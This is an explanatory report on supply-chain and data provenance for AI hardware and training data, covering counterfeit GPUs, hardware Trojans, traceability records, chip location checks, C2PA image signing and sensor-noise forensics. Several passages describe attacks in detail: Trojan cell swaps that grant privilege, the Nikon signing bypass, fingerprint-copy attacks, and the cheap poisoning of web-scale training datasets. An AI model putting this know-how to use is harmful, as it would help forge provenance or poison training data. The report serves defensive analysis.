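These fakes can fool a buyer because the GPU sits under a large cooler. Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* notes that a buyer would have to remove the whole cooling assembly and clean the chip to see it, and that even then the older GPU looks much like the newer one. But none of the three fakes would have worked if tested, since neither a dummy GPU nor a real one on a board wired for a different chip can produce a picture. The October seller avoided that test by offering a board for repair with no cooler. In general, this kind of fraud succeeds if the buyer pays before trying the card.

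Counterfeits made from working chips are harder to detect. A cheaper GPU can run normally while altered firmware reports the name of a more expensive one. To catch this, the buyer has to measure the card's speed and memory and compare them with published figures for the more expensive model.

Forgers also get some of their materials as a result of demand for AI hardware. According to heise online, export restrictions have created a grey market in which workshops move GPUs and memory from gaming cards to new boards for AI data centres. Forgers can use the genuine circuit boards left over, which no longer have their GPUs and memory.

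### Are there counterfeit data-centre accelerators?

No confirmed case of a counterfeit data-centre accelerator is on public record, at least in English.

The nearest case is an unresolved question on Nvidia's developer forum, in a thread called *GPU authenticity*. The owner of some second-hand H100 cards noticed that they reported the model number of the H100 version built as a module for special server boards. They also had warranty stickers that the owner had not seen in pictures of factory-sealed cards. Someone suggested Nvidia's attestation check, which uses the key fused into the GPU, but warned that it authenticates only the chip. If somebody had unsoldered a chip from a server module and got it to work on a card, the check would still succeed. Nobody in the thread established whether the cards were counterfeit, refurbished or just unusual.

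GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found repair shops in China that salvage genuine silicon from dead export-restricted GPUs for reuse. A repaired card is a counterfeit only if the seller presents it as new or as another model. The lack of confirmed cases of counterfeit accelerators is fairly weak evidence that none exist, because buyers of smuggled accelerators have good reasons not to complain in public.

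### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone has secretly added or changed in an otherwise genuine chip, during design or manufacture. It might leak a secret key, switch off a safety check or make the chip fail on command. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues stress in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) that no software update can remove one.

Most companies that design chips send a layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Anyone who can alter that file on its way there, or a single foundry employee with access to it, can alter every chip made from the file.

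Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a Trojan that waits for a signal. Suppose it activates only when one particular 64-bit number appears at one point in the chip. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit numbers, so a tester who tried a billion random ones every second would need about 585 years on average to hit the right one.

Without a reliable tag, an investigator can look for extra or altered circuits. A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, and the layout file gives the type and position of every cell. The investigator can photograph the cells and check them against the file.

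*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested this in 2023 on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, called 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where a smaller number means smaller features. A red team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout file, adding four cells and replacing six, for a total of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It changed the layout files because it could not alter finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. A blue team then had to find the changes without knowing what or where they were. Its task was the same as it would have been with altered chips, because it only had to find where each chip and its layout file disagreed.

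The blue team worked as follows:

1. It milled away the back of each chip and etched off the remaining silicon to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are.
2. It took thousands of pictures with a scanning electron microscope and joined them together.
3. It aligned the result with the layout file and cut out a picture of each cell.
4. To find additions, a program looked for vias, the tiny vertical connections in working cells, wherever the file showed only filler.
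5. To find replacements, the program compared each cell with a reference picture of the same type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

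Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were also 517 false alarms, so about one flagged cell in 15 was a real change, but the flagged cells were few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and the team expects a cleaner laboratory and a better microscope to help.

However, the method requires the original layout file, which a chip's designer has but its buyers do not. It also requires specialised equipment and trained people, and it destroys the chip. A clean result is therefore evidence about the other chips in a batch only if they are the same as the one the laboratory took apart. Dorschel and colleagues note that non-destructive methods are not yet a substitute, because X-ray imaging at this level of detail needs a particle accelerator and infrared imaging is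 too coarse.

The size of AI chips is another problem. The team examined just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip, while an H100 measures 814 square millimetres and has much finer features. If imaging time grew in proportion to area, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an H100. Purpose-built microscopes are faster, but the finer features would require more detailed images.

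### Changes that look identical

The 2023 test did not show whether poor pictures or something about the cells themselves caused the three misses. Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias and averaged up to 50 examples of each type to remove noise.

Their method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first team missed. The test was easier than the original blind one, however, because the earlier results were already public. False alarms among replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip because the program misidentified bright specks in the pictures as vias. They recommend using both methods together.

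More importantly, some cells with different functions look the same. The 2023 red team had replaced cells at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would choose a replacement that resembles the original. Dorschel and colleagues compared all pairs of cells with equal width and different functions. Most were easy to tell apart, but every generation had pairs that were identical or nearly so, and the 28 nm chip had five pairs with identical via patterns. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other, so a swap reverses the logic at that point without changing the image. Better microscopes would reduce noise, but they could not distinguish cells with identical via patterns.

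To show that such swaps matter, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, was enough to make the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so any program could read protected secrets. An attacker would need access to the layout files before manufacture. The researchers did not manufacture the altered processor or examine whether electrical tests would catch the change. This particular Trojan would probably be exposed once a program tried to use a privilege it should not have.

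The defence adds little to a chip's area or power use if the designer acts early. Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer match the picture of the cell it replaced.

Comparing a chip with its layout file misses two kinds of Trojan. A foundry can change how a transistor behaves by altering the impurities in the silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged. Special imaging can sometimes show this, but it costs much more. A Trojan planted during design is already in the layout file, so the chip will match the file.

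### Platform certificates

Most organisations receive their accelerators inside complete servers, which adds another opportunity for fraud. Between the factory and the data centre, somebody may replace a memory module or network card with a used, cheaper or altered one. Boyens, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a NIST guide numbered SP 1800-34, address this problem. One of the main tools for it is the platform certificate, a list of a server's parts that the manufacturer signs at the factory. It works like this:

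1. The manufacturer records the maker, model and serial number of each main part, such as the circuit board, processors, memory modules and drives.
2. It signs the list together with the identity of a security chip on the server's board. This chip holds a secret key of its own, which ties the list to one server.
3. When the server arrives, the buyer's software checks the signature and has the security chip prove that it holds the right key.
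4. The software reads the details of the parts now installed and compares them with the list. The buyer can repeat this for as long as the server is in use.

A missing module or an unexpected serial number shows that something has changed since the server left the factory. The buyer can check thousands of servers with one program, without opening any of them. But the change may be legitimate, such as when a technician replaces a failed drive. Someone then has to update the signed record, or real warnings will be hard to pick out from false ones.

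The certificate cannot show what is inside a part. The software in step 4 generally relies on what each part reports about itself, so a counterfeit memory module that reports the original's serial number will pass. Voltage regulators and other small components often report nothing and may not be on the list. The certificate also won't reveal a bad part that the manufacturer installed unknowingly, such as a recycled chip or a processor with a Trojan. The manufacturer will sign a list that includes the part, and every later check will confirm that the part is still there.

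## How are a component's movements recorded, and who can read the record?

A platform certificate comes from one manufacturer and describes one server as it left the factory. The accelerators inside have usually passed through several other companies first, and each company keeps its own records in its own format. A buyer who wants a chip's whole history has to ask each company separately, and some may have merged or closed.

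*Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, by Pease, Wallace and colleagues, proposes a common structure for these records and a way to link them across companies and industries. NIST published the final version as IR 8536 in September 2026. It is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

### What a record contains

In the July 2025 draft by Pease and colleagues, each record describes one event and has these parts:

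| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Record ID | A number that no other record has |
| Two times | When the event happened, and when somebody recorded it |
| Organisation and subunit | The company, and the factory or warehouse |
| Event type | Make, assemble, ship, receive or employ (put into service) |
| Item ID | The serial number or other tag of the chip, assembly or shipment |
| Links | Pointers to earlier records, each with a hash of the record it points to |
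| Product data | Details that the industry has agreed on, such as the material lot |
| Supplemental links | Pointers to test reports, certificates and similar documents stored elsewhere |

The two times are separate because a company may enter an event long after it happened, and an investigator looking for the chips from one bad week needs the date of the event. A long gap between the two times may also be worth asking about, since someone who writes a record months later can make it fit what has happened since.

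Groups of companies store the records in repositories they run together. A chip maker would write to the microelectronics industry's repository, and a power company to its own industry's. One repository can link to another.

### A chain of four records

Suppose a data-centre operator buys accelerators directly from a chip maker and builds its own servers, as some of the largest operators do. The history of one accelerator might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters instead of 64.

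| Record | Writer | Main content | Hash of the earlier record | Its own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make | Chip maker | Production of accelerator 4471 on 3 March, rated for 85 °C | None | 7c1e |
| 2. Ship | Chip maker | Dispatch of accelerator 4471 on 20 March | 7c1e | b305 |
| 3. Receive | Operator | Arrival of accelerator 4471 on 2 April | b305 | 4f9a |
| 4. Assemble | Operator | Installation of accelerator 4471 in server 208 | 4f9a | e862 |

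A real assembly record would have one link for every part of the server with a history of its own. To check this accelerator, an engineer at the data centre does the following:

1. She fetches record 4, computes its hash and compares the result with the e862 that she has on file.
2. She follows the link in record 4 to record 3, computes that record's hash and compares it with the 4f9a in record 4.
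3. She does the same for records 2 and 1.
4. She reads the serial number from the accelerator itself and checks that it is 4471.

Suppose someone at the chip maker changes the rating in record 1 from 85 °C to 105 °C. The record's hash changes, say to 19d4, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. The engineer sees the mismatch at step 3. Because the other records still match one another, she knows to ask about record 1.

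The forger could hide this by putting 19d4 into record 2, but that changes the hash of record 2, which then no longer matches the b305 in record 3. A forger at the chip maker can't alter record 3, because the operator wrote it. A record is therefore fairly safe once another company has linked to it. Until the accelerator arrives in April, the chip maker can rewrite records 1 and 2 together without anyone noticing, unless the repository prevents changes.

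The last record in a chain has the same weakness. Nothing links to record 4 yet, so only the engineer's own note of e862 protects it.

Matching hashes also do not rule out a copy. A dealer could write a second shipping record that links to record 1 and sell a different chip as number 4471. Both chains would pass every check, and only someone who saw both would know that one make record had led to two chips. A check can also fail when the content has not changed, because the hash changes if a repository returns the same fields in a different order. Pease and colleagues therefore recommend that repositories keep the original bytes or use a format with fixed rules for order and spacing.

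Each record links only to earlier ones, so record 1 does not help the chip maker find every server containing a chip from a week of faulty production. The draft lists records for recalls, returns, repairs and disposal only as ideas for future work.

### Reading the chain without seeing trade secrets

The engineer doesn't need an account with the chip maker's repository. Each link contains a web address, a record ID and two hashes. The record hash is the one she used above. The access hash works like a password. The repository computes it from a few fields of the record, such as the ID and the times, and releases the record only to someone who supplies that hash. Anyone who receives the link can therefore read that record, and no one else should be able to.

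This is convenient but not very secure. Anyone who finds a leaked link can use it. And if the access hash depends only on an ID and two times, someone who knows the ID could try likely times until the hash worked. The draft advises repositories to limit query rates and block this kind of guessing.

Trade secrets stay safe mainly because companies leave them out of the records. A chip maker can keep a test report on its own computers and include only a supplemental link with the report's hash in the record. The buyer knows that the report exists, and if the maker later shows it to the buyer or an auditor, they can use the hash to confirm that it is the same report.

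The remaining information may still be sensitive. Each record gives the company, factory, date and item, so a competitor with enough records could work out how much a factory produces and for whom.

### Shared blockchain or audited log

If a repository could rewrite its contents without anyone noticing, the newest records would be unprotected. An append-only log protects them, and there are two common ways to build one.

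In a blockchain shared by several firms, each member runs a server with a full copy of the log, and a new entry counts only when enough members agree on it. Common designs tolerate dishonest or broken members as long as they make up less than a third of the membership. With seven firms, five have to agree, and the log stays reliable if any two of them cheat. Three dishonest firms working together could get the honest ones to accept conflicting versions of the log.

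The alternative is a log that one operator runs and others check. The operator hashes every entry, pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. This root hash depends on every entry, and the operator signs and publishes it at regular intervals. Outsiders can then ask for two kinds of proof:

- That an entry is in the log. The operator supplies one hash for each level of pairing, and the outsider uses them to recompute the root. For a log of about a million entries this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
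- That today's log contains all of yesterday's, unchanged and in the same order. This proof is similarly short.

An operator who deletes an entry cannot produce the second proof. The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show one to buyers and the other to auditors, so buyers and auditors have to compare the root hashes they receive. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates, and Sigstore's log for model signatures works in much the same way.

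| | Shared blockchain | Audited log |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds entries | The members, by agreement | The operator |
| What a secret change requires | Collusion by at least a third of the members | Two versions of the log, and checkers who never compare |
| Work for each firm | Running a server and storing everything | Keeping a root hash from time to time |
| If the operator or a member closes | The other members still have the log | Somebody else must have kept a copy |
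| Who sees the entries | Every member | The operator, and whoever it admits |

For chips, the audited log is probably the easier of the two to adopt, because competing firms are reluctant to store one another's shipping records. Either kind of log can store hashes instead of the records themselves, which solves much of the privacy problem, but someone still has to keep the records safe.

The main attraction of a blockchain is that it can outlast its members. NIST started with blockchain partly for this reason. In *Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability with Blockchain Related Technology*, Pease, Stouffer and colleagues (2023) wanted a maker's statement about a product to outlast the maker's merger or closure. By 2025, NIST had dropped its preference for blockchain, and the draft of IR 8536 lets each industry choose its own storage.

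### When the first entry is false

Suppose a dishonest distributor in the microelectronics group has a tray of accelerators from scrapped servers. It writes manufacturing records dated this year, then sells the chips. The buyers honestly record receiving and installing them. The chips are counterfeit, but every hash matches, every signature is valid, and the log proves that nobody has altered an entry.

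Neither kind of log can prevent this, because both protect an entry only after somebody has written it. The members of a blockchain agree on which entries were submitted and in what order, without seeing the chip itself. The 2025 draft acknowledges that traceability depends on the integrity of each contributor. It also assumes that every item has a unique ID and that companies can attach it reliably, but leaves the method to each industry.

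A long chain may even make matters worse, since a false first entry looks more convincing with every honest record that follows it.

Several precautions help against false records. A repository can let only the real manufacturer write make records for its products, so a distributor would need stolen credentials to forge one. A chip designer that ordered 10,000 accelerators can count the make records, and finding 10,400 would suggest that the factory had made some for itself. The make record could also include the public key that matches the private key fused into the chip. The buyer could then check that the chip matches its record by having it sign a message. A signed entry in an append-only log also remains as evidence against the company that wrote it, although this helps only after someone has found the fraud in another way.

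### The prototype and the software

In 2023, NIST planned a small prototype with three linked blockchains, one each for microelectronics, industrial control equipment and critical infrastructure. A chip maker would record a chip, an equipment maker would build it into a larger product, and an infrastructure operator would trace the product back before installing it. The operator would also re-check a sample of its products after installation.

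The products in the plan existed only as data, with no physical chips or working software. A prototype like this can test whether companies in different industries can find and verify one another's records, but not whether an ID stays with the right chip, which is the weaker part of the scheme.

The reference software has been slow to appear. The final report's abstract mentions open-source Python code released alongside it, but the code was still under final review when NIST announced the report on 9 September 2026. In mid-November the project page, NIST's *Supply Chain Traceability Principles*, still listed it as forthcoming. The page describes the code as a tool for investigating data sharing in a controlled laboratory, so it won't be a product that a chip maker can simply install.

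Another team at NIST is working on semiconductors. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) reports on a January 2026 workshop where Google, Microsoft, IBM, carmakers and government agencies gave talks, and AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm joined the discussion. Participants broadly agreed that the problem is too big for any one company. They were willing to agree on standards and terms, but few wanted to replace their own tracking systems, and they reached no consensus on who should pay.

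Another difficulty raised at the workshop, which matters for AI accelerators, is that packages increasingly combine pieces of silicon from different suppliers, so a single make record no longer describes a package well. As of May 2026, Lightman and colleagues expected to start on a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop about it in spring 2027.

### The chip industry's objections

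The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, sent NIST a critical response to the draft in October 2025.

It complained in part that the draft misdescribed the industry. The example chain assumes that a manufacturer makes a chip and sells it to an equipment builder. Many companies, including Nvidia, design chips but have no factories, and many chips reach their buyers through distributors. Making a chip can require up to 300 inputs and up to seven border crossings. The four-record chain above has the same fault, because "chip maker" stands for at least a designer, a foundry and a packaging company. The criticism of the example seems fair, but this seems a smaller problem for the method, since more companies can add more records.

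The association was most concerned about secrecy. Its members regard the names of their suppliers as confidential, and a customer may also be a competitor. If a customer learned which outside firm had helped design a chip, it might hire away the engineers and build a replacement. Someone could also send thousands of queries and piece together a company's sales and customers. The association called storing sensitive product data in the system a "non-starter". It wanted a voluntary system that stores only links to data that stays with its owner, and that limits who can query it and how often.

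That would protect secrets better, but the data would be less permanent. If a company closes and shuts down its computers, links to its data stop working. According to the draft, documents behind supplemental links may not last, so the essential facts should be in the record.

The association also objected to the cost of collecting so much data, and argued that tracing chips cannot reliably prevent or detect tampering by skilled and well-funded adversaries. It is right about tampering, because all the records stay accurate even if someone adds a Trojan at the foundry. But the association considered detailed physical inspection too expensive for broad use, so it offered no practical substitute.

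The final version gives more prominence to some of the points the association cared about. NIST put the word "Principles" in the title. The abstract calls the framework conceptual, emphasizes that companies disclose only what is necessary, and says the method needs no central repository. It also distinguishes internal operations data from the event data companies share. The abstract does not attribute any of this to the association, and the draft already included limited disclosure and separate repositories for each industry, so much of the change may be in emphasis. The abstract still mentions "payload pedigree data", which suggests that records still carry some product data despite the association's request.

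### Checking where a chip is

Even an honest chain of records shows only where the companies that handled a chip say it went. A smuggler will stop adding records or add false ones. Governments that restrict exports have therefore become interested in getting location data from the chip itself.

The method works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the result, and the server measures the round-trip time, t. If c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther from the server than c × t ÷ 2.

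For example, suppose an exporter's licence allows accelerators in Singapore, and a server there gets a signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither place. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so assuming a fibre link would lower the limit to 1,000 kilometres. The 1,500-kilometre limit is safer, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

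Because of the signature, a computer in Singapore can't answer for a chip in Shenzhen without forwarding the number to the chip and waiting for the reply. The extra distance would show up as delay.

A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres from the server, a range that includes most of China, but it may still be in Singapore on a congested network. The server therefore has to be close to the chip. The chip's distance from the border matters too. On the stricter figure, a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. Hanoi is less than that from China, so such a reply to a server there would not quite rule out China.

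Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 4 of the 10 milliseconds to sign, the server could subtract them and lower the limit from 1,500 to 900 kilometres. But this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

The check depends on the key staying in the chip. Someone who extracts the key can put it in any computer near the server and pass every time, and Nvidia's attestation system is not meant to withstand that kind of physical attack. An owner can also disconnect the chip, and its failure to respond is a reason to investigate but does not show where it is. Even a correct location does not show who is using the chip, since a customer in another country can rent it over the internet.

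### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make some checks for illegal diversion compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with techniques available when the law takes effect.

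Under the bill, location checks could use software, firmware, hardware or a physical mechanism. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would also count, so the checks would not necessarily be electronic. Rehman reads the bill as offering about four options, and the Commerce Department would choose among them.

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. This objection seems sound, and it would also apply to location checks if an owner knew when to expect them. Rehman also finds the deadlines too long. They were shorter in the May 2025 version, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened them.

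The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. In July, legislators had moved to attach it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). The negotiated text of the defence bill, released on 8 December, included the Act. The defence bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*). Bloomberg reported that the measures had support in both parties and that Congress was expected to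 pass them within days (relayed by AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*). The requirements in the final law may differ from those in the March text.

Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls inside chips. It argued in an August 2025 blog post that a built-in kill switch or backdoor would be a permanent flaw for hackers to exploit. This argument is stronger against a switch that disables a chip than against a signed reply, which gives an outsider no control over the chip. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and supports the Act, told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products.

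## How can sensor readings and training data be tied to their source?

A chip can prove roughly where it is by signing a random number with a private key. A camera with its own key can similarly sign its pictures. The common standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

### Signing a picture at capture

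C2PA calls its signed record a manifest, and a camera makes one like this:

1. The camera takes a picture and computes a hash of it.
2. It writes the hash into a manifest, along with statements about the picture. The manifest must state whether the device created the picture or opened an existing one. For a new picture, it also gives the type of source, so an AI-generated image gets a different entry from a photograph.
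3. The camera signs the manifest and stores it in the image file.
4. A checking program later recomputes the hash, verifies the signature, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted ones.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest, which names the original picture as an ingredient. The edited file usually doesn't contain the original, so a later viewer can't recompute the original's hash. The editing program therefore checks the original when adding it as an ingredient and records the result, which the viewer has to trust.

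Many websites strip the manifest when they resize a picture, so most pictures in a training dataset collected from the web have probably lost theirs. To make lost manifests recoverable, C2PA recommends keeping a copy in a separate repository. A viewer can find the copy using an invisible watermark, or a fingerprint that stays similar when the picture changes slightly. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA advises having a person check the match.

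Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the standard in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* and found further weaknesses. A signature need not cover the whole file, and Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location unsigned so that users can delete it for privacy. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a checking program displayed the false one without a warning. They could also replace the time stamp undetected. A signed picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot programme passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA says manifests can be checked indefinitely, even after a certificate expires, so at least some real systems don't work as intended.

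### The Nikon Z6III

In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign pictures to the C2PA standard. The update was mainly for news organisations and others who need a high level of trust. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to bypass the signing feature.

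The Z6III can combine several exposures into one picture, and it would sign the result even if one exposure came from a camera that does not sign its pictures. In Horshack's demonstration, everything visible in the signed picture came from the other camera, yet a public checking tool accepted it as a genuine Z6III photograph. He needed only two ordinary cameras and did not have to break any cryptography.

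Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) notes that the signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. The flaw therefore let users certify practically any image as a photograph.

Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more cameras from getting certificates. Cameras that already had one could keep signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud. In September, Nikon told users that it would invalidate every certificate issued before the suspension. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November. Nikon wrote in its email that the credentials on existing pictures were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". These included the credentials of photographers who had never used the faulty mode.

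Revocation can't separate genuine pictures from forged ones, because a program that checks for revoked certificates rejects both and a program that doesn't check accepts both. C2PA lets an issuer revoke only some signatures, based on their time stamps. That would help if a thief had stolen a key on a known date, but the Z6III had the flaw from the first day of the service, so no signature predates it.

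The forged picture still passed some checks. The standard makes revocation checks optional for privacy reasons, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools skipped them by default. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested Horshack's picture, Adobe's tool showed the signature as valid, another approved tool showed it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

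### Between the scene and the signature

Even without a flaw like Nikon's, a signature identifies the device that signed a picture but does not show that the scene was real. A false scene can enter in two places.

One weak point is between the sensor and the signing software. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that a signing program cannot check whether the pixels it receives came from the sensor, so it will also sign a fake video that someone feeds into the device. The paper proposes encrypting and authenticating the data from the sensor onwards, and signing it in a protected part of the processor. This would matter for the inspection camera described earlier, whose sensor and processor are separate parts from different suppliers.

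A camera can also take a genuine photograph of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to detect this by recording extra information at capture, which Sony can use to verify that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image. As of December 2026, the service covers only still pictures, and the signing licence costs $24.99 a year. Sony states that it verifies how a photo was made, but not whether claims about what it shows are true. For instance, a photo of a staged accident could pass the check because the scene is three-dimensional. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signed history cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

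### Identifying a sensor by its noise

Most cameras don't sign their pictures, but an investigator can sometimes tell which camera took a picture from the errors its sensor left in it. No two pixels are equally sensitive. A pixel that is 1% too sensitive will record 202 instead of 200, and 101 instead of 100. The error is too small to see, but it recurs in every picture the camera takes. Across millions of pixels, these errors form a pattern called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU).

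Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, describe the usual method:

1. **Extract the noise.** A program smooths a picture to get a clean version, D, and subtracts D from the original. The remainder, R, contains the sensor's pattern along with other noise.
2. **Estimate the pattern.** The program combines many pictures from one camera. For each pixel, the estimated error is the sum of R × D over all the pictures, divided by the sum of D². Random noise mostly cancels out. Bright pictures count for more, because the pattern is stronger in them.
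3. **Compare.** The program measures how well the noise in a new picture correlates with the pattern. It squares this correlation and divides it by the average squared correlation when the pattern is shifted out of place. A high score suggests that the camera took the picture.

Investigators often use a threshold of 60, but it no longer works well for phones. Modern phones process their pictures heavily, and this leaves marks that all phones of the same model share. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found such patterns in several Galaxy models and showed that these cause false matches. Raw images, which skip much of the processing, avoided the problem.

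Loison and colleagues tested 30 recent phones with 20 reference pictures and 20 test pictures each. To limit false matches to 5%, they needed score thresholds between 213 and 2,652, depending on the phone and its software. They then tried taking a picture's score against the suspected phone and subtracting its average score against other phones of the same model and software version. This largely cancels out what the phones have in common.

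This table gives the share of pictures that each method matched to the right phone, at a false match rate of 5%.

| Phone | Standard score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 Pro XL | 52.5% | 77.5% |
| Google Pixel 10 Pro | 50.8% | 60.0% |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra (three software versions) | 30.0–51.7% | 44.0–70.0% |
| Apple iPhone 17 Pro Max (three software versions) | 11.2–32.5% | 77.5–93.8% |

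So each phone's own pattern survives the processing. But the test was easier than a real case, because the right phone was always among the candidates. When the program compared a picture with a wrong phone, it subtracted the average score of the other phones. These included the right phone, which pushed the wrong phone's score down. This would not happen if investigators did not have the right phone. Loison and colleagues also had at most six phones of each kind, and they consider a 5% false match rate too high for forensic use.

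A sensor's noise resembles a physically unclonable function, but the sensor puts its pattern in every picture it takes. *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* (2026) explains that someone with enough of a camera's pictures can estimate its pattern and add it to an unrelated image without touching the camera. The triangle test can detect this because the copied pattern keeps statistical traces of the pictures it came from. The investigator needs some of those pictures, which are easier to get if they are public.

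Sensor noise is therefore better evidence against people who haven't thought about it than against people who have. Sensor noise may work fairly well for the inspection camera, because industrial cameras generally process their images less than phones do.

### Versions of a dataset

A camera's signature covers one picture in its original form. A developer who collects thousands of pictures will usually crop and resize them, which changes each picture's hash, so the dataset needs its own record.

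Datasets also change over time. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a data vendor's cleaning procedure or a web crawler's rule for removing duplicates may change without any announcement of a new version. Even changing the settings that route incoming data can alter the training set. They recommend recording the state of each source when the data arrives, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

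Tools such as DVC and lakeFS save a snapshot of a dataset, a fixed reference to its exact contents at one moment. The developer can keep adding pictures and still record which snapshot each training run used. If the inspection camera starts to miss scratches after an update, the builder can compare the snapshots used to train the old and new models.

A single hash for a whole snapshot can show that something has changed, but finding which samples changed requires a hash for each one. Per-sample hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION-5B, because whoever controls a web address can replace the picture there after the dataset's publisher has checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimated that an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier dataset,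 for about $60.

If the publisher lists a hash with each link, a developer can reject any picture that no longer matches its hash. But websites often resave pictures for harmless reasons, so the developer will also lose many good ones.

### A hash tree with eight samples

Sometimes an outsider needs to know whether one sample was in a dataset that its owner won't publish. If it was, the owner can prove it with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, which is the same structure that protects an audited log.

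Take a dataset of eight photographs. With invented hashes of four characters, the owner's tree looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single photographs, 1 to 8 | a1f0, 3c92, 77be, 0d45, e81a, 5b6c, 9f23, c4d7 |
| Pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8) | 62e9, b817, 1fa0, d35c |
| Fours (1–4, 5–8) | 48cb, 9e76 |
| Root | 27fd |

The owner publishes only the root, 27fd, on the day of training. A year later, a photographer asks whether the dataset included photograph 3, of which she has an exact copy. The owner gives her its position and three hashes: 0d45 for photograph 4, 62e9 for photographs 1–2, and 9e76 for photographs 5–8. She then does the following:

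1. She hashes her own copy and gets 77be.
2. She combines this with 0d45 and hashes the result, which gives b817.
3. She combines 62e9 with b817, which gives 48cb.
4. She combines 48cb with 9e76, which gives 27fd, the published root.

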